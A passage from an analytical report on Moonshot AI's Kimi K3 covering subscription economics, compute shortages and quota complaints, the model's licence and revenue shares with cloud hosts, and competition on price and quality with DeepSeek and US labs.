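Moonshot limits such losses with monthly and five-hour allowances, but these still seem to be worth much more than the fee. In *Kimi K3其实“贱卖”了* (TMTPost, 2026), 超聚焦 cites one programmer's estimate that the 199-yuan plan in China (about $29) covered between 1,200 and 2,800 yuan of use at API prices. Few businesses have the margins needed to break even on such use. If a subscriber used 1,200 yuan's worth, serving K3 would have to cost Moonshot less than 17 percent of the API price. At 2,800 yuan, the limit would be about 7 percent.

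Moonshot can still make money on such a plan if most subscribers use little of it. If serving K3 costs half the API price, the plan would cover its costs if the average subscriber used less than a third of the smaller allowance, or a seventh of the larger one. Casual chatbot users might well stay below that, but programmers who choose a plan after comparing it with API prices probably won't, and K3 appeals especially to them.

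### The pause in new subscriptions

On Sunday 19 July, three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions to new customers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's projections and nearly reached the limit of its computing capacity. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* reported that Moonshot told users K3 had been more popular than it expected and "our GPUs are feeling it", referring to the chips that run AI models. The company reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and promised to reopen sales gradually as it added more. The pause applied only to consumer plans, so developers could still buy access through the API.

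Turning away subscribers was a reasonable choice for a company short of chips. Moonshot lost some revenue but probably freed capacity for API customers, who paid more for it.

At the same time, Moonshot tried to sell the Kimi app and Kimi Code separately. Until then, a single membership, at 49, 99, 199 or 699 yuan a month, had covered both. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reported that the aim was to distribute computing power more evenly. A separate coding plan would also have let Moonshot charge its heaviest users more without raising the price for everyone else. The company briefly offered coding plans at 99 and 299 yuan, but only the 299-yuan plan included the faster model and the full million-token limit.

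Customers who wanted both research tools and coding complained that they might have to pay twice, and Moonshot then withdrew the new plans. On 20 July it admitted that it had not explained the change clearly and told existing members they could still renew or upgrade their old plans. New customers still could not subscribe on 22 July, according to 超聚焦.

Moonshot has since reopened subscriptions, as Cheng confirmed around 20 August in *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. The exact reopening date is unclear, but the company's pricing page from 28 July already invited readers to sign up for a membership, so sales may have resumed within ten days. Cheng concluded that Moonshot's investment in computing had probably not kept up with the demand that K3 created.

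### Complaints about quotas

The underlying problem remained after Moonshot reopened sales. On 10 August, Moonshot introduced a memory feature that read users' conversations in the background and counted this against their paid allowance without warning them, TMTPost reported. Complaints multiplied after K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October. Within 12 hours, subscribers reported that they had nearly used up their allowances on tasks that had barely started.

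One subscriber on the 199-yuan plan asked K3.1 Pro to review the structure of a software project. The model started five more agents, and together they used up the five-hour allowance in just over ten minutes. Another user asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test of AI models. The drawing took an hour and 47 minutes and used 87 percent of a five-hour allowance.

Two days after the launch, Moonshot apologised for restricting access and for using up subscribers' quotas unnecessarily. It gave every subscriber a one-time credit of a quarter of the monthly allowance and promised that Kimi would start fewer unnecessary agents and write shorter output. TMTPost counted this as the company's third apology in six months. By early November, some subscribers with allowance left, including a few who had already upgraded, were still seeing messages that Kimi was busy and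 that they should try again later or upgrade.

K3.1 Pro's lower price did not help much because the model produces so much output. It generated about 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 87 million for the models tested. One long-time subscriber calculated that the extra tokens cancelled out the discount, so a task cost about as much as it had with K3. Subscribers don't pay for the extra output, so Moonshot has to either cover the cost or let their allowances run out sooner, which subscribers complained was happening.

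### Limits on chips, and a margin nobody outside knows

Moonshot cannot end the shortage with money alone. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, observed that American rules restrict the chips a Chinese lab can obtain but not the capital it can raise. A successful share sale would therefore pay for more chips without giving Moonshot free access to the best ones. On Nvidia's figures, a newer chip does at least five times the work of an H200 on K3.

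According to a Bloomberg report cited by TMTPost, a considerable part of Moonshot's computing capacity also comes from Alibaba, which lets it use about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement. Moonshot has to use the same chips to serve subscribers and API customers and to train its next models. TMTPost argues that a company in this position is better off letting large cloud providers run K3 and taking a share of their sales.

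The size of that cluster allows a rough check of the earlier calculations. Annualized revenue of $1 billion is about $114,000 an hour. Spread over 20,000 chips, that is $5.70 per chip-hour, or $2.85 if Moonshot had 40,000 in all. Both figures are well above the $1.35 an hour that an H200 would earn in Nvidia's test. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed about 84,000 chips to reach its August revenue. It therefore probably serves its customers more efficiently than in that test, has better chips, or earns a good deal from light subscribers and cheaper models.

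Moonshot has not published accounts, and its gross margin can't be calculated from the $2.85 or $5.70 an hour alone. Neither the rent it pays nor the number of chips it reserves for research is public, and it may have added capacity since Bloomberg's report. On August's sales of up to $83 million, a gross margin of 60 percent would have left Moonshot about $50 million that month for research and everything else, while a margin of 20 percent would have left about $17 million.

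## What publishing the weights costs Moonshot and what it brings in

Moonshot earns a gross margin only on the requests it serves itself. Now that it has published K3's weights, any company with enough chips can also serve the model without having paid to train it. Moonshot released the weights under a new licence that requires large hosts to sign an agreement first, and by September it was reportedly due a share of what Amazon earns from K3.

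### How free weights take money from the lab that trained them

Suppose a lab spends $200 million on training a model and expects to sell 50 trillion output tokens before a better model replaces it. Inference costs $6 per million tokens and training adds $4, so the lab has to charge $10 per million to break even. A host that downloads the weights pays only the $6 for inference, so it can charge $7 and make a profit.

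The lab loses customers if it keeps its price at $10. If it matches the host's $7, it has $1 per million tokens left to put towards training, which recovers only $50 million of the $200 million even if every customer stays. The Next Web described this structural problem.

Hosts were free to do this with Moonshot's earlier models. In February 2026, Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to models from many developers, added Kimi K2.5 and five other Chinese open-weight models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). K2.5's licence did not require Amazon to pay Moonshot.

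### Who sells K3 and at what price

On the day K3's weights came out, seven hosts offered the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests to many hosts. Willison noted that most charged the same as Moonshot. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that K3 had more than ten hosts by about the end of August, including Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean, Modal, Baseten and DeepInfra.

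Some companies that sell K3 are resellers that pass requests on to Moonshot or a host and keep the difference in price. Moonshot loses little to them, because they still have to buy the tokens from whoever runs the model. Hosts run K3 on their own chips. DigitalOcean chose the hardware, tuned the software and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks before it sold access. Together AI serves K3 from its own machines in the United States under a partnership that also covers Moonshot's future open-weight models.

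Most hosts charge about the same for K3 as Moonshot does, $3 and $15 per million tokens, and DigitalOcean charges slightly less. Hosts with different chips and costs would normally charge different prices for the same free model. 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices, but thought the similarity showed that hosts were not acting entirely independently. Modal, for instance, worked with Moonshot before the release so that it could offer K3 immediately.

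Revenue shares may also keep prices up. A host that owes Moonshot 30 percent keeps $10.50 of each $15, so it has less room for discounts than one that owes nothing. K3 was scarce in its first weeks, which gave hosts little reason to compete on price.

Some hosts offer discounts to customers who can wait. Doubleword, another host, charges the usual $3 for input and $15 for output when it answers immediately, but $2.15 and $11.25 for requests that it can answer later. If a customer can wait up to 24 hours, input costs $1.50. Delaying requests lets a host run them on chips that would otherwise sit idle.

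Neither Moonshot nor the large hosts seem to have published how much K3 traffic they carry, so outsiders can't tell how much business Moonshot loses to them, but it could be a lot. If K3 accounted for 5 percent of the 40 trillion tokens a day that Cloutier and colleagues reported for Fireworks, and the requests resembled the median one in SemiAnalysis's recordings, Fireworks would be selling about $350 million worth of K3 a year at list prices. That is more than a third of Moonshot's annualized revenue in August.

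### What K3's licence allows

Moonshot AI's K3 licence begins much like the MIT licence, a short and very permissive text common in free software. Anyone may use, copy, change and sell the model, as long as they include the copyright notice. It then adds two conditions for large businesses.

The first condition applies to "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders use or further train a model with meaningful control over the inputs. Selling API access is the standard example. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the whole group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

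The $20 million threshold applies to all of the group's revenue, not just sales of K3 or model access. A small hosting company with $2 million in sales would need an agreement if its parent company sold $30 million of furniture. Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it.

The second condition requires a commercial product that uses K3 to display "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. The $20 million in the hosting rule is a yearly figure for the whole group.

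| User | Agreement needed? |
|---|---|
| A company of any size running K3 only for its own staff | No |
| A host whose group takes in $20 million a year or less | No |
| A host whose group takes in more than $20 million a year | Yes |
| A maker of a coding tool with K3 built in, with no hosting business in its group | No |
| A marketplace that only forwards requests to hosts | No |
| A customer using K3 through Moonshot or a certified partner | No |

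Customers of Moonshot and its certified partners do not have to display the name either. This exemption gives large software companies a reason to buy K3 from a partner instead of running it themselves, and the partner may owe Moonshot a share.

The licence lets two large groups use K3 without paying. A bank, for example, can run K3 for 50,000 employees and owe Moonshot nothing. It doesn't need its own data centre, because it can rent machines from Amazon, and none of that rent goes to Moonshot. Amazon has published instructions for running K3 this way, which HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reprints.

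The other group is companies that build K3 into a product. The maker of a coding tool, for example, could use K3 to compete with Moonshot's own Kimi Code. Alibaba's newest licence for its Qwen models covers this case, with separate terms for large hosts and for "AI work assistants", which include coding and office tools, according to 华尔街见闻.

### How the terms have changed since K2

Moonshot published K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added rule about displaying the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* still classes that licence as permissive. K3's naming rule has the same thresholds, but Interconnected confirms that the hosting agreement is new. Hosts that want to avoid paying can still offer the older, less capable Kimi models.

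TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that others can also download and run K3.1 Pro, which is built on K3. The same hosting rule probably applies to K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot is unlikely to have dropped it just as large hosts were beginning to accept it. K3's licence does not settle the terms, however. It covers models that other people derive from K3, but Moonshot owns both models and can license each one as it likes.

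### Whether K3 still counts as open

Willison observed that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", not "open source". Stanford computer scientist James Landay insisted on the same distinction in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

By the usual meaning of the term, K3 is an open-weight model with a commercial restriction. Researchers, small hosts and businesses that use it internally can download the weights and use them without asking, but larger companies need permission to serve it. Some users don't think K3 qualifies even as open-weight. In a discussion on Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot publishes its models, one of them argued that a model with this restriction is really a "licensable model". That is a fair description for a company like Amazon, but it is wrong for those who don't need permission.

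Other Chinese developers have chosen different terms. 华尔街见闻 found that DeepSeek V4 Pro uses the unmodified MIT licence, while Tencent's Hy4 preview and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash use Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. None of the three requires large hosts to sign anything. MiniMax requires commercial users above a certain revenue to get written permission. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 applies only to hosts whose group takes in more than $10 billion a year, and it requires them to pass a security review rather than pay a fee. 钛媒体's *免费的代价* nevertheless describes a trend among Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax of turning open-source licences into a way to charge.

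### How Moonshot could enforce the rule

Moonshot can easily identify hosts that sell K3 openly, because they advertise their models and prices. The licence permits use only on its stated conditions, so a large host without an agreement would be using the model without permission. Moonshot could sue, although it is unclear how far copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a computer produced in training.

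Moonshot can also reward hosts that cooperate. Getting K3 to run well takes a lot of work, and a partner can start before the weights are public. A host that refuses to sign would start later and could not count on Moonshot's help with the next model.

Use of a model inside another company's product is harder to detect. After reports in March 2026 that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison reproduced. The post said Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". But another company could train K3 further, rename it and tell nobody. If that company sold API access to the renamed model, K3's hosting rule would still apply, but Moonshot would have to recognise the model as its own before it could enforce the rule.

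Even when a host is honest, the payment it owes Moonshot can be hard to calculate. A business might sign a $40 million annual contract with a cloud company that includes storage, reserved chips, several AI models and a volume discount. Moonshot and the cloud company then have to decide how much of the $40 million counts as K3 revenue. Moonshot would want to check the token counts, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

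### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from services related to K3, according to three people familiar with the talks. Reuters reported this on 26 August in a story that appeared in The Jerusalem Post as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. The licence itself does not specify a revenue share. Moonshot and the three companies had not yet agreed on the split, on access to data or on how to audit token use, and the sources warned that the talks might not lead to a deal.

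Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, the sources said. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, had announced a revenue share with Moonshot in July without giving the percentage.

K3 became available on Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September, according to DoNews' *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) that Moonshot's revenue sharing with foreign cloud companies had taken effect. Yicai also reported that Alibaba's cloud service sells K3 under a similar arrangement.

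钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* carried almost the same wording 11 minutes before Yicai's story, so both probably relied on the same briefing. Amazon sells K3 and has revenue far above $20 million, so the licence requires it to have an agreement with Moonshot, which makes the reported revenue share believable. Neither report gives a percentage or names Microsoft or Google as having signed.

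Both reports describe payments based on how much customers use the model, but neither makes clear whether Amazon agreed to pay a percentage of sales or a fixed amount per token. A fixed amount would avoid most arguments about discounts and bundled contracts, because Moonshot would only need a reliable count of tokens.

### Why the contracts add a political risk

A host that downloads free weights has no business relationship with their developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that it is unclear whether American courts would let the government ban hosts from using the weights. Downloading a model might count as receiving information, which is exempt from some of the legal powers the government could use.

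Signing a contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction. The US Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and sanctions can forbid Americans to do business with a named company. If the US government used either power against Moonshot, American hosts could no longer pay it. The larger hosts might also have to stop selling K3, because they need an agreement with Moonshot to host it.

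Moonshot faces a realistic risk of being put on a US trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add the company to one, Reuters reported. American officials accuse Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from copying another model's output and credits its own design changes.

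### What a 30 percent share is worth

If a host sells $50 million worth of K3 a year and pays Moonshot 30 percent of that, Moonshot receives $15 million without paying for any of the chips. If Moonshot served the same customers itself at a gross margin of 30 percent, it would also keep $15 million, after spending $35 million on inference. At a margin of 60 percent, it would keep $30 million.

That comparison assumes all those customers would have gone to Moonshot if no host had offered K3, but some would have chosen a different model. The table shows the annual gross profit Moonshot gives up, in millions of dollars, if all, half or a fifth of the $50 million would otherwise have gone to it.

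| Moonshot's own gross margin | All | Half | A fifth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 30% | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 6 |

If the host pays $15 million, Moonshot clearly loses out only if it has a high margin and would otherwise have won more than half of the sales. If the host pays nothing, every amount in the table is a loss.

Moonshot would also need chips to serve the customers itself. At August's rough estimate of $2.85 to $5.70 in sales per chip-hour, generating $50 million a year would take between 1,000 and 2,000 chips, which Moonshot needs for its existing customers and for training.

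American hosts can also use better hardware. If Nvidia's figures hold in practice, a 30 percent share of a GB200's K3 sales could bring Moonshot $2.30 to $3.80 an hour, more than the $1.35 in total hourly sales from an H200 that it rents itself. The host would keep $5.40 to $8.80 an hour to pay for the chip and make a profit.

The disadvantage is lower revenue, probably $15 million instead of $50 million. For revenue shares to add $100 million a year, or a tenth of August's annualized revenue, hosts would have to sell $333 million worth of K3 if they pay 30 percent, or $500 million if they pay 20 percent.

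### What Moonshot gains by publishing

Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks the biggest benefit of publishing the weights is access to other companies' chips. Chan told Scientific American that by publishing a model, "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access while other companies host the model and bring it to more users.

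K3's launch supports this. Moonshot was the only company selling K3 for 11 days before it released the weights, but it had to stop accepting new subscribers after three days. Exclusive rights weren't worth much to Moonshot while it was turning customers away.

Chan's argument is incomplete because a lab can use other companies' chips without publishing its weights. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock and keeps the weights private. Moonshot could have offered K3 to Amazon on the same basis and charged for every use, including the internal use that is now free. The case for publishing therefore depends on what Moonshot gains from it beyond what a private deal with a few large cloud providers would bring.

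Publishing the weights also brings Moonshot attention. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones, according to Interconnected. Few people in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open-weight models worked well and cost little. A private deal with Amazon would have been much harder to get if American developers had not known the company.

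Publishing the weights also attracts customers who refuse to send data to a Chinese company, since they can run K3 on their own machines or buy it from an American host. Moonshot earns nothing from those who run it themselves, but they wouldn't have paid Moonshot anyway. Landay warns that public weights don't remove every concern, because outsiders who cannot examine a model's training still may not know what is in it.

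Publishing the weights also makes it safer for developers to adopt a model from a young company that might raise prices, run short of chips or be hit by sanctions. A business that has built its software around K2.6 can keep using it after Moonshot withdraws it in December, because anyone with the weights can run it.

Moonshot also gets some of the work on a public model for free. Hosts and the developers of programs like vLLM compete to make K3 run faster, and their improvements can help anyone who runs it. Publishing may also help with hiring, since researchers often want others to be able to use and examine their work, but no figures show how many of Moonshot's employees came for that reason.

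Commercial benefits may not be the only motive for publishing weights. Xi Jinping has called for openness and sharing in AI in a speech, and Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* argues that Chinese labs have followed his call even when it costs them money. Quartz describes their open models as a bet on influence that will take years to produce results, and notes that none of the labs is making money from it yet. Alibaba kept its most powerful models closed earlier in 2026 but reversed that policy after Xi's speech.

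### Whether the gains outweigh the losses

Publishing the weights was probably the right choice for K3's first months. Moonshot could not have served many of the customers who went to hosts, and others would not have bought from a Chinese company. It therefore lost few sales it could have made, and the new licence gave it a claim to some of the money from the sales hosts made instead. Moonshot had taken the same risk with K2 and K2.5 without any right to payment from hosts, although those models helped create the demand for K3.

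Publishing the weights will cost Moonshot more if it raises more money and gets more chips. It could then serve more of the customers who go to hosts, and a 30 percent share will look less attractive than a good margin of its own. Free use inside companies and in other firms' products will also cost it more, because it could have served more of that demand itself.

Moonshot may not be able to keep charging hosts 30 percent either. 华尔街见闻 considers that the most a lab can charge while its model is ahead. A cloud company that can offer a similar model under the MIT licence has little reason to pay that much. Moonshot's income from hosts, like its own prices, therefore depends on how long K3 and its successors stay ahead of the free alternatives.

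## Whether customers will keep paying Kimi K3's price

The API brings in more than 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue, and API customers can leave whenever another model does the same work for less. K3 launched at more than three times the price of its closest Chinese rival. Moonshot kept its best model at that price for 99 days, then replaced it with a more capable one that costs a third less.

### How easily an API customer can leave

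To use a language model, a program sends a request to a web address with the text, the model's name and a key that identifies the customer. Moonshot's API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* explained that developers could start using Moonshot's K2.7 Code by changing the address and the model name. Willison tried K3.1 Pro on its release day with a command that works for any service using OpenAI's format.

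This compatibility makes it easy for American labs' customers to try Kimi and equally easy for Moonshot's customers to leave. Moonshot's customers have no subscription to cancel, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. A customer that buys through OpenRouter only has to change the model's name to switch.

Changing the code to use another model is easy, but a company also has to test the new model on its own work, because the new model may misuse a tool or ignore an instruction that K3 follows. At a bank, the security department may also have to approve the change. But a company that has already approved several models might start sending its hardest problems to Claude Opus 5.5 and routine ones to DeepSeek. Moonshot would then lose revenue even if the company kept using K3 for other work.

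### What might hold customers

Moonshot's own applications are harder to replace than its API. Kimi Code got a desktop version on 21 September, and programmers who have set it up for their projects may not want to repeat that work with another tool. Kimi Work, an assistant for office tasks, connects directly to Chinese sources of financial and company data. DoNews nevertheless considers Moonshot at a disadvantage in office software, because ByteDance and Tencent already run the programs where many Chinese companies keep their messages and documents. It thinks Moonshot has a better chance in coding, where a lab can tune its model and its application to work together.

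Moonshot is also trying to get Kimi built into large companies' systems. On 10 September it started a programme with IT firms, including Chinasoft, Kingsoft Cloud and AsiaInfo, whose engineers install Kimi at customers' offices while Moonshot provides the technology and support. A week later it launched a package for the finance industry, whose first customers included ICBC, one of China's big state-owned banks, and the brokerage China Securities. A bank that has connected Kimi to its data and checked it against its compliance rules will probably take much longer to switch to another model than a start-up would. But the IT firms could install a different model next time, and DoNews points out that Moonshot's bargaining power with them depends on having a better model than its competitors.

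There is little evidence yet that any of this keeps customers. Moonshot does not seem to have published renewal rates or how much existing customers spend each year. The desktop application, the programme with IT firms and the finance package are only about three months old. The strongest evidence is the prepayments and spending commitments that Jiemian reported in March, but customers made those when Kimi was much cheaper, to secure scarce computing capacity.

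### Prices at K3's launch and now

*China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) compared the prices of a million output tokens soon after K3 came out.

| Model | Output price, July 2026 | As a share of K3's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 333% |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | 6% |

K3 was much cheaper than Fable but expensive compared with all other Chinese models. This was new for Moonshot. Handy AI's *Model Drop* on K3 noted that the company had promoted its K2 models as nearly matching the best at a tenth of the cost. Some customers had chosen Kimi to save money. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote in June that the cryptocurrency company had halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM.

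For a million tokens, K3.1 Pro costs $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The table gives list prices as of 25 November from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), except for the Opus 5.5 price, which is derived from Willison's comparison.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
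| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

Moonshot still charges $15 for K3's output, but new customers have little reason to pay it. Customers who can wait for their answers can have Moonshot process their K3 and K3.1 Pro requests in batches at 60 percent of the standard price.

The cut did not restore Kimi's price advantage over American models. Customers can now get a recent model from Anthropic or OpenAI for the same list price, without the political complications of a Chinese supplier. Moonshot therefore has to compete on quality, which it can do in some kinds of work. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 64. In Moonshot's own comparison on a scientific version of the test, K3.1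 Pro scored 38 percent and the more expensive Opus 5.5 scored 63. Franzen added that DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models were still cheaper than Kimi.

Moonshot closed the K2 models to new users on 31 October and will withdraw them in December, so the remaining customers will have to decide by then whether Kimi is worth a higher price. K3.1 Pro's output costs two and a half times as much as K2.6's, but the cost of the median request in SemiAnalysis's recordings, which is mostly cached text, would rise by only about half, from 3 cents to 4.6. Customers who refuse to pay that can buy K2.6 from another host or switch to a different model.

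### What a finished task costs

Token prices are a poor guide to what customers pay, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Suppose one model costs $15 per million output tokens and uses 20,000 of them to fix a bug, so the fix costs 30 cents. A second model costs $5 per million but uses 80,000 tokens, so each attempt costs 40 cents. If the second model also fails one time in five and has to start again, its average cost per successful fix is 50 cents.

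K3 uses a lot of tokens. When DoNews tested it, the model spent much of its time generating draft answers and counterarguments before replying. K3.1 Pro also uses a lot of tokens. Its list prices are exactly the median for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but its average cost of $2.11 per task in October ranked 85th out of 113, counting from the cheapest. That figure can't be compared with K3's cost per task, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between.

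DeepSeek still has the advantage in cost per task. In August, after DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis found that the model cost less than a tenth as much as K3, Cheng reported. V4 Pro's overall score was lower, so customers had to decide whether K3's better results were worth paying more than ten times as much.

A more expensive model could easily be worth its price for supervised work. If one model costs $2.11 per task and another costs a tenth of that, the cheaper one saves $1.90 per task. That pays for less than two minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, so the expensive model is the better buy if it saves more than two minutes of corrections per task. But a company that runs 100,000 simple tasks a month without anyone checking each one would save $190,000 a month with the cheaper model.

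Much business use of AI seems to be for simpler tasks. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using the best models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". An AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests. K3 is open but priced more like premium models, so it could lose routine work to DeepSeek and the hardest work to Anthropic.

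### Kimi on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes weekly counts of the tokens each model processes on its marketplace. K2.5 and K2.6 appeared in its rankings soon after their release. K3 briefly entered the top ten but had dropped out by about 20 August, even though Chinese models held six of the places. Cheng thought K3's cost and Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity might explain the drop better than any dislike of the model.

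Kimi has since recovered. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, K3.1 Pro ranked seventh in the week to 7 December with 4.98 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 came first with 77.8 trillion, nearly 16 times as many. K3.1 Pro's use over the previous 30 days was almost three times that of the 30 days before. It is cheaper and better than K3, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the lower price.

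刘 (2026) reported in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that K3.1 Pro received 10.1 percent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on writing code, second to Opus 5.5 with 22 percent. The DeepSeek model received 5.2 percent, though it was used much more. Programmers who could have switched to DeepSeek by changing the model name were paying more for Kimi, which is probably the best evidence that Moonshot can charge a higher price.

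Other customers also pay for quality. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in the week of 23 November, while closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Customers were therefore paying roughly ten times as much per token for closed models. But the average price per token across all models fell by 84 percent between early January and late November, as paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending only 8.4-fold.

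At K3.1 Pro's prices, SemiAnalysis's median request would cost about 32 cents per million tokens of all kinds. That is well above the average of 12 cents that customers running agents on OpenRouter paid in the week of 9 November.

These data cover only traffic through OpenRouter. They exclude direct requests to Moonshot's API, sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, models that companies run on their own machines, and the Kimi applications. At 32 cents per million, 4.98 trillion tokens a week would bring in about $83 million a year, some of which would go to other hosts. That is less than a tenth of Moonshot's annualized revenue in August, so most of its customers probably don't appear in the rankings. Those who do chose a service that makes switching easy, so they may care more about price than a bank with a contract.

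### A cheaper Kimi and a more expensive GLM

On 11 September, less than two months after launching K3, Moonshot released K2.8 Preview, a model for coding and agents that was meant to come close to K3 at a lower cost. Moonshot did not announce a price, but DoNews compared what Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, charged for each model and estimated that K2.8 Preview cost half as much as K3. DoNews saw the release as an attempt to fill a gap in Moonshot's range after users complained that K3 was expensive and slow.

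Moonshot released the cheaper K2.8 Preview in September and cut the price of its best model in October, which suggests it had found too few customers willing to pay $15. The cheaper model alone would not necessarily be a sign of weak demand. Companies often sell several versions at different prices, and a model that needs fewer chips could earn as good a margin as K3 while easing the shortage.

Z.ai, by contrast, raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter while use grew by 400 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi启动IPO，赶在市场不再按梦想定价之前* (2026). If customers had kept buying the same mix of models and tokens, their spending would have risen about ninefold. 凤凰网 regards the ability to raise prices without losing customers as a strong sign in any mature industry.

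That evidence supports Moonshot's case less than it seems to. Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5, in February, so customers were paying more for something better. Demand for agents was also growing so fast that use might have risen even more at the old price. And Z.ai's prices started low, since GLM-5.2 still cost less than a third as much as K3 in July. Z.ai's increase shows that very cheap models can become more expensive, but it doesn't show that customers will pay $15, or even $10, once a good alternative costs $4.40.

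Moonshot's annualized revenue jumped after K3's launch, which shows that many customers were willing to pay $15 while the model was new and ahead of every other open-weight model. Its revenue since August would show whether they stayed, but those figures are not public.

### DeepSeek's low prices

DeepSeek has chosen to charge very little and attract as much use as possible. Its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($70 million), according to a report by The Information that 晚点LatePost cited. That was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which would therefore have been about $7 million.

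Moonshot probably took in between $110 million and $135 million over the same seven months. This range adds an estimate for July to the earlier estimate of $81 million for the first half. Moonshot seems to have earned more than DeepSeek despite having a far smaller presence on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's low prices have made it popular, but had not made it a large business as of July.

Moonshot could hardly copy this strategy. It would have to sell more than 11 times as many output tokens at $0.87 to earn what it does at $10, and it has repeatedly run short of chips even at the higher price. While chips are scarce, a company does better by charging more and serving the customers who value its model most.

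DeepSeek can still limit what Moonshot charges. It belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, so it has been under less pressure to earn money from its models, although Cheng notes that, unusually, it has sought outside investment this year. 凤凰网 says Alibaba and ByteDance can also afford to lose money on models that bring customers to their other businesses. Moonshot has no other business to cover such losses. If these competitors keep improving their models without raising prices, Moonshot will have to keep cutting its own prices or stay clearly ahead of them.

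### American pressure on Kimi's customers

More than half of Moonshot's revenue, or over $500 million a year at August's rate, comes from outside China. The company does not publish how much of that comes from American customers. If half of it did, a ban on American companies buying from Moonshot would cost it about a quarter of its revenue.

Gordon reported in July that American government officials were discussing ways to make Chinese open models less attractive, perhaps by supporting American ones. Congress was also investigating companies that used Chinese models, including Airbnb and Cursor. Airbnb replied that it used only a limited number of them, all open-weight and run by approved American providers. Moonshot would have earned nothing from that arrangement under its older licences, and at most a share of revenue under K3's.

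No general ban on using Chinese models seems to have followed. Amazon began selling K3 in September, two months after Bessent threatened to put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and OpenRouter was still offering K3.1 Pro in early December. Even without a ban, an investigation can reduce Moonshot's sales. A company that can change models in an afternoon may prefer to switch before it has to explain its choice to Congress, and it can now choose American open-weight models from Nvidia and Thinking Machines.

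### The copying accusations and the chip rule

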